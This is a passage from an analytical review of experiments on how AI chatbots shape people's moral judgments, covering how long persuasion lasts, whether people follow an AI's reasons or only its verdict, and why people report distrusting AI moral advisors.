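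The researchers take this as proof that the persuasion lasted, but if one set of ratings stays the same while the other falls towards it, the chatbot's effect has shrunk. To find out whether any of the effect remained, they would need to take discussed and undiscussed acts that started with equally high ratings and compare how much those ratings changed from first to last. They do not report that test. The claim that the effect grew has even less support, because the further change after the conversation was not statistically significant, and ratings would probably have drifted somewhat in that direction without any chatbot.

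The participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, which gives a small test of whether the change spread to another attitude. Someone who comes to see favouritism as less wrong would normally want a milder punishment for it. Punishment ratings did shift in the chatbot's direction at first, but two weeks later the overall difference between discussed and undiscussed acts had disappeared. In the smaller group that the chatbot had urged to be stricter, punishment ratings were higher at the follow-up than at the start, though not immediately after the conversation. The researchers note that they had instructed the chatbot to target immorality and not punishment. That is a fair explanation, but if the participants' values had changed, their views on punishment should have changed too, even though the chatbot wasn't targeting them.

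### Measuring the values themselves

Both of these studies infer values from verdicts. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) instead used a standard values questionnaire, in which people read short descriptions of others and rate how similar they are to each one. The 200 American participants advised people with real dilemmas taken from Reddit, such as whether to accept a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. They did this three times in one session, with a different dilemma and different questionnaire items each time, so nobody could simply repeat an earlier answer.

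Before writing the second piece of advice, 150 of the participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had instructed to help people think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Those who talked with a model then put more weight on personal values, such as achievement and independence, relative to social values, such as tradition and concern for others. The shift was moderate (d = 0.37 to 0.51) and similar for all three models. It came mainly from higher ratings for personal success, and people did not report caring much less about others.

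In Rahman and colleagues' study, the shift had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which participants handled without AI. That task took only about six minutes. With groups of 50, the study could have missed a small remaining effect, and a chatbot that tried to persuade people might have a longer-lasting one. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about studies that measure values only once, straight after a conversation, because a brief shift can look like a change of values at that point.

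### Eight weeks of quiet argument

The longest experiment concerned a political opinion. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who used it for ordinary tasks such as planning trips. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot could raise the subject only when it was relevant, briefly, and at most once per conversation. Other participants used the service without this instruction. After eight weeks, some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

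The eight weeks of quiet argument shifted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero. On a more sensitive scale of three questions, the shift was 0.034 standard deviations, just large enough to detect. The single open conversation shifted support by 21 points, or 0.36 standard deviations on the same scale.

Much of the difference comes from how seldom the subject came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations with the people it was meant to persuade, and 40% of those people never saw a mention, even after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But among people who did receive the quiet arguments, Velez and colleagues still estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is weak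 persuasion, and the sentences about basic income came to about 54 words in a typical quiet conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

The two figures were also measured after different delays. People answered the survey immediately after the open conversation, but many had last seen a quiet argument days or weeks earlier. Among people who, in the 24 hours before the survey, had a conversation that offered an opening for the subject, the quiet effect was about 0.10 standard deviations, three times the overall figure. These people were not a random group, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the effect of each remark fading quickly. It is also unknown how much of the 21-point shift would have lasted, because the researchers cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later when the quiet effect proved so small.

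In a trial run on the same service, such an effect faded. For about a week before the main experiment, the chatbot gave some participants a one-sided case that social media is good for mental health, and gave others a balanced account. The researchers paid people to discuss the subject, so nearly everyone could hear the argument. The one-sided case moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations at the time. The effect was about 0.10 after three weeks, between 0.06 and 0.08 over the following weeks, and 0.03 after nine weeks, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

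A researcher who had stopped after three weeks would have found well over half of the change in opinion still in place and reported it as lasting. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* likewise found that AI conversations could make people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but what happened in the following months is unknown. The shifts that Lyu and colleagues measured might have levelled off after two weeks or continued to fade, and nobody has yet followed moral judgments for long enough to tell.

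### Why moral judgments may behave differently

Opinions about basic income are an imperfect guide to moral judgment because they depend partly on facts, such as what the payments would cost and whether people would stop working. A chatbot can change someone's mind about the policy by changing their beliefs about these facts, without changing their values. A sacrificial dilemma fixes the facts in advance, so an argument has to change how people weigh them.

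It is less clear which kind of view is easier to change. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. Convictions about honesty or loyalty, which people have acted on since childhood, could be even harder to change. But hardly anyone has a settled view about smothering a baby to save a village, and nothing in ordinary life will probably challenge a new one. A shift in judgment about such a case could therefore last for weeks and still reveal little about the convictions people live by.

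A general moral outlook would also have more chances to come up than a single policy. A chatbot instructed to promote one economic policy can do so only when the economy comes up, while one with a general moral outlook could express it in the advice people already ask for about careers, relatives and money. Velez and colleagues note that outside auditors could more easily detect steering on many topics at once, and even their restrained chatbot made people slightly more likely to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them. But a chatbot can have a consistent outlook without its company trying to steer anyone.

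People who ask what they should do have also invited a full answer, so their situation is more like the open conversation than the quiet one. They won't necessarily move by 21 points, because the open chatbot was instructed to argue against whatever people believed, and ordinary chatbots are not. But the 1-point figure comes from people who had not asked for an opinion, so it is weak evidence that the seller who asks whether to keep a promise would move as little. Even a 1-point shift could matter if millions of people moved the same way.

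## Do people follow the AI's reasons or only its verdict?

How far a change in someone's moral judgment extends to other cases depends partly on what caused it. Suppose a chatbot advises the laptop seller to keep the promise because the uncle is relying on it. If that reason convinces the seller, they can apply it to the next promise and recognize when it no longer applies, for instance because the uncle has since bought another laptop. A seller who keeps the promise only because the chatbot recommended it has to ask again next time, and will get that case wrong if the chatbot does.

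People who adopt an AI's view because its reasons convinced them can go back and examine those reasons, though bad arguments can be convincing too. If they simply defer to the AI, they can only examine how far to trust it as a source. Most persuasion experiments measure how much people's views change, which can be the same in both cases.

### Two routes to persuasion

Social psychologists have long drawn a similar distinction. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) separates a central route, in which people think carefully about an argument's merits, from a peripheral route, in which they respond to a simple cue such as an expert or attractive speaker. For example, someone who hears the US Treasury Secretary propose a tax reform might go to the library, consult tax lawyers and rework their own taxes, or they might support the reform because the Secretary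 seems credible. Most people fall somewhere in between, depending on how much they care and how able they are to follow the argument.

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, showed how an experiment can separate the influence of arguments from the influence of their source. They played 145 students at the University of Missouri a recording in favour of a compulsory exam before graduation. Some students heard strong arguments, backed by statistics, and others heard weak ones, such as an anecdote about a friend who took such an exam and now had a prestigious job. The researchers told some students that the recording was based on a report by a commission chaired by a Princeton professor, and others that it was based on a report by a high-school class. They also told some students that the exam might start the following year,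 and others that it might start in ten years. Students who might have to take the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while the others responded mainly to the expertise of the source.

Experiments on AI advice may overstate how much people rely on cues, because the participants are usually judging somebody else's problem rather than their own.

An AI's use of arguments does not show whether readers follow its reasons or only its verdict. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of everyday conversations, found that LLMs persuade mainly through logic, evidence and structured reasoning, while people rely more on emotion and social pressure. But a reader can take a tidy list of arguments as a sign that the advisor is competent without following any of them. To find out whether the arguments matter, researchers have to change or remove them and see whether people are still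 persuaded. Landes and colleagues worked towards this in three studies with UK participants, varying first the advisor and then the arguments.

### The same advice from a philosopher and a chatbot

In the first study, 189 people judged six everyday dilemmas, including the laptop sale and a choice between a friend's birthday party and a concert by a favourite band. With each dilemma they read four sentences of advice, all written by GPT-4o. Some participants always received egoistic advice, which favoured the person's own interests, and others always received altruistic advice. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". Participants then used a slider to mark what should be done, from −50 (the egoistic option) to 50 (the altruistic one).

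People who read egoistic advice gave answers about 13 points more egoistic than people who read altruistic advice. The label changed this gap by only about 2 points, even though participants rated the philosopher as more reliable. But with about 47 people in each group, the margin of error on that 2-point difference is roughly ±11 points, so one label could still have been much more persuasive than the other.

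If the labels really made no difference, people were not deferring to the philosopher's expertise. But the study could not show whether the reasons mattered, because they were identical under both labels.

### An advisor with a terrible record

The second study let 490 people form their own opinion of the advisor. They first judged either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car, then helped test an experimental system called AdviceAI, which was in fact GPT-4o. They asked it two questions of their own and watched it advise on another dilemma. The researchers had instructed it to be as useful as possible for some participants and to give the others advice that looked useful but was not. When one participant in this second group asked how to deal with teammates who were not doing their share, it recommended "daily interpretive dance sessions" and at least three varieties of potted plants.

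Participants noticed the difference in quality. On a scale from −50 to 50, their average rating was 38 for the useful version and −33 for the useless one. AdviceAI then presented one of the sensible texts from the first study, and participants judged the original dilemma again.

AdviceAI's bad record made no measurable difference to how far its advice shifted people. The published estimates imply that egoistic advice shifted them by about 18 points whether AdviceAI's earlier answers had been useful or useless. Altruistic advice shifted them by 6 points after useful answers and 11 after useless ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is firmer evidence than the first study's, because the margin of error allows for the bad record having reduced the advice's effect by about a fifth, but not much more. Yet people who had seen the bad record rated AdviceAI as less trustworthy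 at the end and said they would be less willing to follow its advice.

People may have judged the final text on its merits. Landes and colleagues point out that they may instead have deferred because this particular answer looked sensible. In that case, readers accepted the recommendation because the text was coherent and on topic, without weighing the reasons for it.

### Why selfish advice moved people further

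Participants in the second study moved further after egoistic advice (22 points on average, counting movement in either direction) than after altruistic advice (15 points), even though they rated AdviceAI as less trustworthy when it gave egoistic advice.

This may be because most people already favoured the altruistic option. In the third study, which used the same method, the average first answer was about 25 on a scale from −50 to 50, so altruistic advice could move the average by at most 25 points and egoistic advice by 75. Most people have also heard the case for keeping promises many times, so they learn little from a chatbot that repeats it. A special weakness for advice that excuses selfishness seems a poorer explanation, because nobody in this study stood to gain from the sale of the laptop, although it would fit the earlier dice experiment, in which advice to lie for money worked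 and advice to be honest did not.

To compare the two kinds of advice fairly, researchers would need people who start near the middle of the scale, or dilemmas that divide people evenly.

### Sentient laptops and fortune-telling squirrels

The third study varied the reasons. All 663 participants used the useful version of AdviceAI and ended up with a recommendation to take the egoistic option. Some saw the same sensible reasons as before. Others saw a recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to make the text about as long as the other versions, because people might otherwise have treated length as a sign of quality. The rest saw absurd reasons, including that laptops might "feel underappreciated if sold for only $200" and that "mythical fortune-telling squirrels" favoured the higher price.

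The table shows how far people moved, on average, towards the recommended option on the 100-point scale in the second and third studies. Some figures come directly from the paper, and the rest are calculated from its estimates.

| Study | Advice | Movement towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Second | Egoistic, after useful answers | 18 |
| Second | Egoistic, after useless answers | 18 |
| Second | Altruistic, after useful answers | 6 |
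| Second | Altruistic, after useless answers | 11 |
| Third | Egoistic, with sensible reasons | about 10 |
| Third | Egoistic, recommendation only | 7 |
| Third | Egoistic, with absurd reasons | −7 |

The difference between sensible reasons and no reasons was not statistically significant. Landes and colleagues conclude that people were deferring, but not blindly, using a rule of thumb that the advice "seems good enough". Many people use a chatbot's computer code or a low-stakes email in a similar way, checking that nothing is obviously wrong without working out whether it is right. This explains why the potted plants did no harm, since people were checking the current answer and not the advisor's history, and why a bare recommendation did nearly as well as an argued one, since neither contained an obvious mistake.

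The rule of thumb explains the squirrel result less well. Rejecting advice should leave a person's view unchanged, but these participants moved 7 points away from the advice. The researchers had not predicted this and advise caution about the result. They suggest that bad signs carry more weight than good ones. Another explanation is that readers took the absurd reasons as evidence that there was no decent case for selling, which would be a crude way of weighing reasons but not deference. Some participants may also have taken such a silly answer as a hint to disagree.

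Asking people whether they followed the AI's reasons or only its verdict does not help much. Compared with participants who read only the recommendation, those who read sensible reasons said the advice made them rethink their answer more, but their answers did not move significantly further. Participants also largely rejected the idea that the recommendation was in itself a reason to change their answer.

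### A way out of the dilemma

Krügel and colleagues found much the same in their follow-up on the bridge dilemma. People who read a recommendation with an argument approved of pushing the stranger at nearly the same rate as people who read only the recommendation. With around 300 people in each group, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, which is small compared with the gaps of 43 and 57 points between people given argued advice for pushing and people given argued advice against it. If those gaps are real, and not a result of excluding some participants from the analysis, the verdict accounts for most of them.

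This result is puzzling if people follow chatbots because chatbots argue well. *Justification optional* notes that a chatbot is arguably no moral authority but can produce plausible arguments, so people should have been swayed by its arguments. The arguments made no difference when the chatbot was labeled a "moral advisor" either. The paper therefore suggests that advice of any kind might offer an easy escape from a moral dilemma. People could get advice before chatbots existed, but chatbots make it available at any hour and on almost any subject.

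Wanting to escape discomfort is different from wanting to save effort. A person might spend an hour agonising over the bridge dilemma and still be relieved when somebody else decides. But if people only wanted a way out, the squirrels should have provided one, so perhaps the way out also has to look respectable.

Participants in the study by Tamura and colleagues reversed more often when they found a dilemma difficult. The escape account would explain this, but so would people weighing the argument, because a small consideration can tip someone who is nearly undecided. Wolff describes AI advice as an "effort-reducing heuristic" and found that people who thought the advice helpful were more likely to revise their decisions. They might have found it helpful because it spared them some thinking or because it gave them a good reason, so this finding doesn't distinguish between the two explanations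 either.

### How strong is the case for deference?

The argument that people defer to the AI's verdict depends on sensible reasons adding nothing to a bare recommendation, and a non-significant difference does not establish that. In the third study of Landes and colleagues, the reasons added about 3 points. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 4 points, so the reasons might have added nothing or as much as 7 points. An extra 7 points would have doubled the effect of the recommendation. The effect also varied between samples. The same egoistic text from the same useful advisor moved people by 18 points in the second study but only about 10 in the third, so a single comparison is weak evidence about a difference of 3 points.

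The third study, like the one by Tamura and colleagues, had no group that answered twice without advice, so we also don't know how much people's answers would have changed anyway. If 3 of the 7 points came from being asked again, the recommendation alone moved people by 4 points and the version with reasons by 7, and the reasons would look much more important.

The sensible reasons may also have been weak. The third study used only egoistic advice, and participants in the first study had rated the quality of egoistic advice at an average of 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for altruistic advice. Readers who weighed the reasons and found them weak would have been swayed little more than readers who saw none, so the result is compatible with people taking reasons seriously. Good reasons for an altruistic choice might have had more effect, at least among people inclined to be selfish.

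Perhaps the most serious problem is that readers can supply their own reasons. The bare recommendation about the laptop came with a reminder of both prices, and the advantage of an extra $100 is obvious. A recommendation to sell could have prompted people to reconsider the money after dismissing it, and those who then changed their minds would have done so for a reason, even though the text never argued for it. The bridge dilemma has the same weakness, because the five lives are part of the story. A better test would use a case in which the deciding reason is hard to see, such as a medical decision with an unfamiliar side effect. If people changed their judgments just as much without being told about the side effect, they could hardly have been responding to it.

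Both experiments tested whether the AI's arguments had an effect, and neither found a clear one. The results therefore don't support the view that people follow AI advice because its arguments convince them. There is good evidence that a verdict given without reasons can influence people, but the evidence on how much the reasons add is weak.

### Does conversation change the route?

Four sentences on a screen give readers little reasoning to evaluate. In a conversation with a chatbot, they can ask why, raise an objection and hear a reply, which might lead them to engage with the reasons. It might also wear them down, or leave them with the impression that the chatbot has an answer for everything.

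How long a change lasts is a clue to whether people followed the AI's reasons or only its verdict. Petty and Cacioppo hold that changes produced mainly by thinking about arguments last longer, predict behaviour better and are more resistant to later counterarguments. For this reason, Landes and colleagues expect the shifts in their studies to be fairly short-lived. They contrast these shifts with an experiment in which short exchanges with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%, an effect that had not faded significantly after two months. But belief in conspiracy theories, like opinions about basic income, depends on facts that a chatbot can supply.

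Neither the experiments by Lyu and colleagues nor *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* included a chatbot that gave only a verdict, so they cannot show that the arguments caused any lasting shift.

Longer reasoning makes a better impression. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants decided how to split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT and others with another participant. ChatGPT wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisors, and explained its recommendations more often. Participants found ChatGPT much more convincing. When the advisors suggested an amount, ChatGPT suggested £37 and people suggested £36.

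Average donations were £26 after talking to ChatGPT, £28 after talking to a person and £30 without advice, and the differences could be due to chance. ChatGPT used eight times as many words as the human advisors and made a more convincing case, but it had no detectable effect on donations. The human advisors had no detectable effect either, so these results can't show whether people follow an advisor's reasons or only its verdict.

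### An experiment that could tell them apart

An experiment could vary the recommendation and the reasons separately. One chatbot would recommend an option and argue for it, another would only recommend it, and a third would give the same reasons without a recommendation. A fourth group would talk about something else. This design works for written advice but is awkward in conversation, because people will ask the second chatbot why, and it will seem broken if it keeps dodging the question. Its users might then resist the recommendation because of the dodging rather than the lack of reasons.

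A more revealing study would let people have a full conversation with the chatbot and then test what they took from it. Suppose the chatbot has persuaded someone that the seller should keep the promise because the uncle is counting on the laptop. The researchers could then change the facts so that the uncle has bought another laptop and would be glad not to buy this one. Someone who had adopted the chatbot's reason should now accept the online sale, while someone who had adopted only its verdict should be more likely to keep saying that the laptop should go to the uncle.

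Researchers could also tell participants afterwards that a coin toss had decided which side the chatbot argued for. This removes any reason to defer to the chatbot's opinion without weakening its arguments. People who deferred should move back towards their first answer, while people who weighed the arguments should mostly keep their revised one. Some might move back simply because they felt manipulated, so another group should read a recommendation without arguments and then hear about the coin toss. That group would show roughly how far people move back when they had little but the verdict to go on.

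Ideally, the participants would bring a decision of their own, because the Missouri students paid more attention to arguments when the exam might affect them. Independent judges would have to rate the arguments before the experiment, by some standard other than persuasiveness. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) sets out the objection that research in Petty and Cacioppo's tradition defines strong arguments as those that persuade, which makes it nearly true by definition that strong arguments persuade people who think about them.

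If answers vary as much as they did in the third study by Landes and colleagues, an experiment would need more than 800 people in each group, almost four times as many as that study had, to have a good chance of detecting a 3-point difference between advice given with reasons and advice given without them.

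## Why do people say they distrust AI on moral questions?

People objected to machines making moral decisions years before ChatGPT was released. In the first of nine studies in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018), 242 people in the US and Canada read about a new car model. Half read that a human driver would make the life-and-death decisions, and half that a computer program would. On a five-point scale of how acceptable this was, the human driver averaged 4.33 and the program 2.80. The gap is very large, but 2.80 is just below the middle of the scale, so on average people were closer to neutral about the program than to rejecting it outright.

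Participants in the later studies objected in the same way to machines making parole, medical and military decisions. They still objected when the researchers told them the decision had turned out well, so expecting worse results can't fully explain why they objected.

### Minds that seem to think but not feel

Bigman and Gray explain the objection through mind perception, the way people judge whether something has a mind and what kind. Psychologists separate judgments of agency (the capacity to think, plan and carry out intentions) from judgments of experience (the capacity to feel emotions and sensations such as fear and pain). People think machines have some agency, because machines can play chess and do hard calculations, but hardly any experience.

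A moral decision-maker clearly needs agency. Experience usually matters for whether something can be wronged, which is why people who think animals feel little are more willing to eat them. Bigman and Gray argue that experience also matters for making moral decisions, because empathy involves feeling pain on someone else's behalf. An advisor that has never felt anything may seem unable to grasp what is bad about hurting people.

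Their evidence for this is mixed. Participants who saw less of a mind in the machine also found its decisions less acceptable, but this is a correlation. People who dislike the idea of a machine making moral decisions might deny it a mind for that reason. Making a machine seem more capable of feeling did not reduce participants' objections. Perhaps no description could make a machine seem to feel enough, but the result casts some doubt on the idea that missing emotions are the main problem. Making the machine seem more expert did reduce objections, though only when its advantage over humans was especially obvious.

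People also objected less when the machine only advised and a human made the final decision. Someone who asks a chatbot about a promise still makes the decision, so the figures for self-driving cars probably overstate how much people object to this kind of help.

People also distinguish between deciding what is right and checking whether someone has followed the rules. In one study in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 people considered an AI for one of these two jobs. Their preference for the AI averaged 47 for checking compliance and 34 for making moral decisions, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. When asked why, 35% of those who considered the checking job mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% for the deciding job. Others thought moral decisions were too emotional, subjective or complex for a machine. A machine's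 lack of feeling can therefore count in its favour when the job is to apply a standard people have already chosen.

### What a verdict reveals about the person who gives it

People judge moral advisors partly by what they recommend. If someone answers a trolley problem by saying that it is fine to push a stranger off a bridge, listeners may wonder what that person would do to them. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett tested this in 2016, in work that Myers and Everett review. Participants read about one person who would push the stranger because "it is better to save five lives than one", and another who refused because killing is wrong even when it has good consequences. They rated the person who refused as more trustworthy and trusted that person more in a game played for money. Several other research groups have since found the same preference.

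One explanation is that refusing to sacrifice someone signals commitment to other people. A friend who would never sacrifice anyone is safer to have than one who would do so to save more people. In support of this, people were less distrustful of a utilitarian who said the decision had been very hard. The other explanation is predictability, since "never kill" is easier to anticipate than "kill when it does more good". The evidence for this conflicts. In a 2021 study by Turpin and colleagues, the distrust disappeared when the researchers made the utilitarian seem more predictable. But participants in the 2016 study preferred someone who respected other people's wishes, even when this meant breaking a moral norm, to someone who followed rules whatever the harm.

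The preference for people who refuse to sacrifice one person to save others has limits. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, object that earlier research used a narrow set of dilemmas and did not test whether details such as the harm being fatal make a difference. The advisor's role may matter too. In a study of 23,000 people in 22 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic, political leaders lost trust by supporting compulsory tracing devices but gained it by wanting to send medicine wherever in the world it would do the most good. Both positions are broadly utilitarian, so people were not simply reacting against utilitarianism.

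### Human and artificial advisors compared

Myers and Everett combined these two lines of research in four studies with 2,604 people in the UK. They tested whether people trust an artificial moral advisor less than a human one, and whether utilitarian advice also lowers trust in the AI.

In the first study, 1,008 people each read two sacrificial dilemmas and said what they thought was right. In one, the victim's death was the means of saving the others, as in the footbridge case, and in the other it was a side effect, as in the switch case. Participants then read one sentence of advice on each dilemma, with a different advisor for each. One advisor appealed to the greater good and the other to the duty not to kill. Half of the participants were advised by two human experts, and half by two AI systems giving the same advice.

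People trusted the AI advisors less than human ones, were less willing to rely on them for other issues, and were more willing to blame someone who followed their advice. A second study with 1,030 people found the same. The gap in trust was moderate. The published statistics imply that in a randomly chosen pair of people, one who rated human advisors and one who rated AI advisors, the first would give the higher average rating a little over 60% of the time in both studies, where 50% would mean no difference. Ratings of the AI advisors tended to be above the middle of the scale, so strictly speaking participants trusted them, but less than they trusted humans.

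Utilitarian advice lowered trust when the victim's death was the means of saving others, and raised it when the death was a side effect. Much of this difference reflects whether participants agreed with the advice, because 70% favoured the sacrifice in the side-effect cases and only 42% did in the others. But when Myers and Everett compared people who agreed equally with the advice, they found that in both kinds of case people trusted the advisor who opposed the sacrifice slightly more.

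The second study replaced the side-effect cases with dilemmas about impartiality. In one, an engineer had to choose between spending a week building houses for a charity and spending it with her lonely mother, who was recovering from an operation. Across the two impartiality dilemmas, only 22% of participants favoured the impartial option, and people had less trust in advisors who recommended it. This penalty disappeared once the researchers controlled for whether participants agreed with the advisor, but the penalty for recommending that someone kill for the greater good remained.

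The University of Kent's summary of the research, *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, says people trust AI less than humans "particularly when AI systems base their advice on utilitarian principles". That suggests utilitarian advice reduces trust in an AI more than trust in a human, which the results do not support. The loss of trust was not significantly larger for the AI in either study. In the second study, recommending a killing reduced trust in the human more, once the researchers controlled for agreement with the advice. The research on character suggests a reason. If people take a refusal to kill as a sign of commitment to others, a human advisor can gain more trust by refusing, and lose more by recommending the killing, than a machine that nobody expects to be committed to anyone.

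### Expecting a utilitarian machine

Myers and Everett also asked people how surprising they found the advice. People were less surprised by utilitarian advice when it came from an AI than when it came from a human, and the reverse was true for advice against the greater good. They trusted advice less when it surprised them.

The remaining two studies tested these expectations in reverse, by showing people an advisor's pattern of answers and asking whether the advisor was human. In the larger one, 377 people read about a man who must kill one innocent colleague to stop a bomb that would kill five others. They then read one version that replaced the man with a woman, which should make no moral difference, and another that raised the number of people at risk to about 1,000, which might. The table shows how the four advisors answered and how they ranked for trust.

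| Advisor | Man, five lives | Woman, five lives | Man, 1,000 lives | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Highest |
| Always sacrifices | Kill | Kill | Kill | Middle |
| Responds to the number of lives | Refuse | Refuse | Kill | Middle |
| Responds to the change of sex | Refuse | Kill | Refuse | Lowest |

Predictability matters, because people had the least trust in the advisor that changed its answer for no good reason. But it can't be the only thing that matters, since the first two advisors were equally predictable and people put more trust in the one that refused. People didn't reward good judgment much either. They trusted the advisor that took account of 1,000 lives about as much as the one that would have killed in every case.

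When participants were asked which advisor was most likely to be an AI, 48.5% chose the one who always sacrificed, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The one who always refused was the most common choice for the human, at 38.2%. In the smaller study of 189 participants, which had no advisor who always sacrificed, participants most often thought the erratic one was the AI. People may therefore have two pictures of a machine, one coldly calculating and one confused, and favor the first when both are options.

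Myers and Everett suggest that people may dislike machines making moral decisions partly because they expect machines to give utilitarian advice. This explanation fits their results, but they did not test it directly. To do so, researchers could convince some participants that an AI usually refuses to sacrifice people, then measure whether the gap in trust between AI and human advisors closes.

### Good advice as a fluke

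After reading the advice, participants said whether they expected to agree with the same advisor on a different moral problem. Agreeing with a human advisor made them more confident of agreeing again than agreeing with an AI did. Myers and Everett conclude that people think good moral advice is more likely to be a fluke when it comes from an AI. The evidence for this was weak in the first study (p = 0.031) but much stronger in the second (p < 0.001).

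This suspicion is reasonable. When a friend says that the laptop seller should keep the promise, the seller learns that the friend probably takes promises seriously and will still do so next month. A chatbot may say the same thing without having a stable outlook. ChatGPT, for example, gave contradictory answers when Krügel and colleagues asked it about the trolley problem.

But someone can doubt a chatbot's advice in general and still think it is right about the laptop. Most of the questions in these studies were about the advisor overall, such as how trustworthy it is or whether people would rely on it for other issues. Myers and Everett did not measure whether anyone changed their judgment after reading the advice.

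### Trust and influence in 12 countries

Claessens and colleagues studied 6,896 participants in 12 countries for *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026). Participants generally trusted human advisors more than AI ones, and trusted advisors less when the advice was utilitarian. They still tended to move their own judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological.

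People therefore trusted deontological advice more and also moved further towards it, so what people say they trust bears some relation to what influences them. Stated trust is still a poor guide to whether an AI will influence them at all. Human advice may have a larger effect, but these findings rule out the idea that people who trust AI less than humans ignore its advice.

The stronger influence of deontological advice is harder to reconcile with the bridge experiment by Krügel and colleagues, where ChatGPT's advice to push the stranger seemed to account for most of the effect. That interpretation relied on a rough comparison with another study, so the newer finding deserves more weight. The difference could also come from the dilemmas, because advice can't change people's judgments much when they already agree with it.

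### Choosing a source and choosing an answer

All of these studies used advice that the researchers wrote or attributed to an advisor. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) instead compared an AI with a respected human advisor in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They took 20 dilemmas from readers of The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and had GPT-4 answer each one in Appiah's style. A pilot study tested the answers on three groups: ordinary people, business students, and a small panel of academics and clergy. No group found Appiah's answers more useful than GPT-4's when they did not know who had written each answer. Overall, people preferred GPT-4's answer in 57% of direct comparisons.

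In the main experiment, 642 participants each considered five dilemmas. Some saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. Others read an answer from each, with the sources labelled, and said which was more useful. The rest did the same without the labels.

| What participants saw | Preferred the human | Preferred the AI |
|---|---|---|
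| The dilemma only | 72.6% | 27.4% |
| Both answers, labelled | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Both answers, unlabelled | 46.3% | 53.7% |

Meincke and colleagues interpret the first figure as strong algorithm aversion, a preference for human advice even when a machine's is as good or better. But people who haven't seen the advice don't know how good it is, so preferring a human expert may be a sensible guess, especially for anyone who has seen a chatbot make things up.

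The fall from 72.6% to 53.2% may partly reflect people overcoming a prejudice once they see good advice, but the two groups also answered different questions. The first group chose whom to ask, while the second chose which text was more useful to the reader. Someone could want to hear from a human and still find the AI's text more useful, so the fall would probably have been different if both groups had answered the same question. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

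Only the labels differed between the labelled and unlabelled answers, so comparing them isolates the effect of naming the sources. Naming them raised the preference for the human by about 7 percentage points, which is good evidence of algorithm aversion but a much smaller effect than one might infer from the 72.6%. Participants who saw the labels also rated the expert's answers 0.28 points higher than the AI's on a seven-point scale, while the ratings did not differ significantly without labels.

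People also paid attention to what the answers said. In four of the 20 dilemmas, the AI was less popular with people who had read its advice than with people who had seen only the dilemma. In these four, which were mostly unemotional cases such as whether to move someone's unattended beach gear, Appiah had told the reader plainly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was abstract.

### Why distrust is weak protection

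The experiments give several reasons to think that AI may change people's minds on moral questions even if most of them say in a survey that they distrust it.

*A moral Turing test* found that people agree less with moral judgments they believe an AI wrote. But this effect is small and leaves most of the AI's influence in place, as it did in Krügel and colleagues' experiments. Landes and colleagues found human and AI advice equally persuasive, even though participants rated the human higher. Wolff also found no meaningful difference in persuasive impact between the two in any of four studies.

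*Robots in the moral loop* shows how an advisor can influence people who distrust it. One cadet wrote that the robot's system probably had "some decent informational backing" but that they did not completely trust its moral reasoning. Cadets who followed its recommendation gave their own reasons, such as that fewer deaths are better, and Tossell and colleagues found none who described following it blindly. Yet about half of the cadets the robot advised had changed their answer after its first recommendation. If they felt they were recognising a good point, as they may have been, their distrust of the robot would have given them no reason to resist.

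Distrust probably does more to keep people from asking at all. Someone who would never take a moral question to a chatbot avoids its direct influence, and experiments can't show this because they give the advice to everyone. How much this protects people depends on who else they can ask. In most of these studies the alternative was a human expert, but few people can take their own moral questions to an expert like Appiah. Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026), in *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, found that people in both China and the United States trusted AI less than those close to them but more than distant others. They measured general trust, not moral trust, but the ranking suggests that a person with nobody close to ask might well prefer a chatbot to a stranger.

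Experience with chatbots may also weaken the reluctance. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* (2026) covers a UK poll by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank. More than half of the adults who had turned to AI for personal or relationship advice found it more helpful than their friends or family. These people had chosen to ask AI, so they were probably less wary of it than average, and they could find its advice helpful without trusting its morals. But people who have found a chatbot helpful with one quarrel are likely to consult it about the next, even if they say in surveys that they distrust AI on moral questions.

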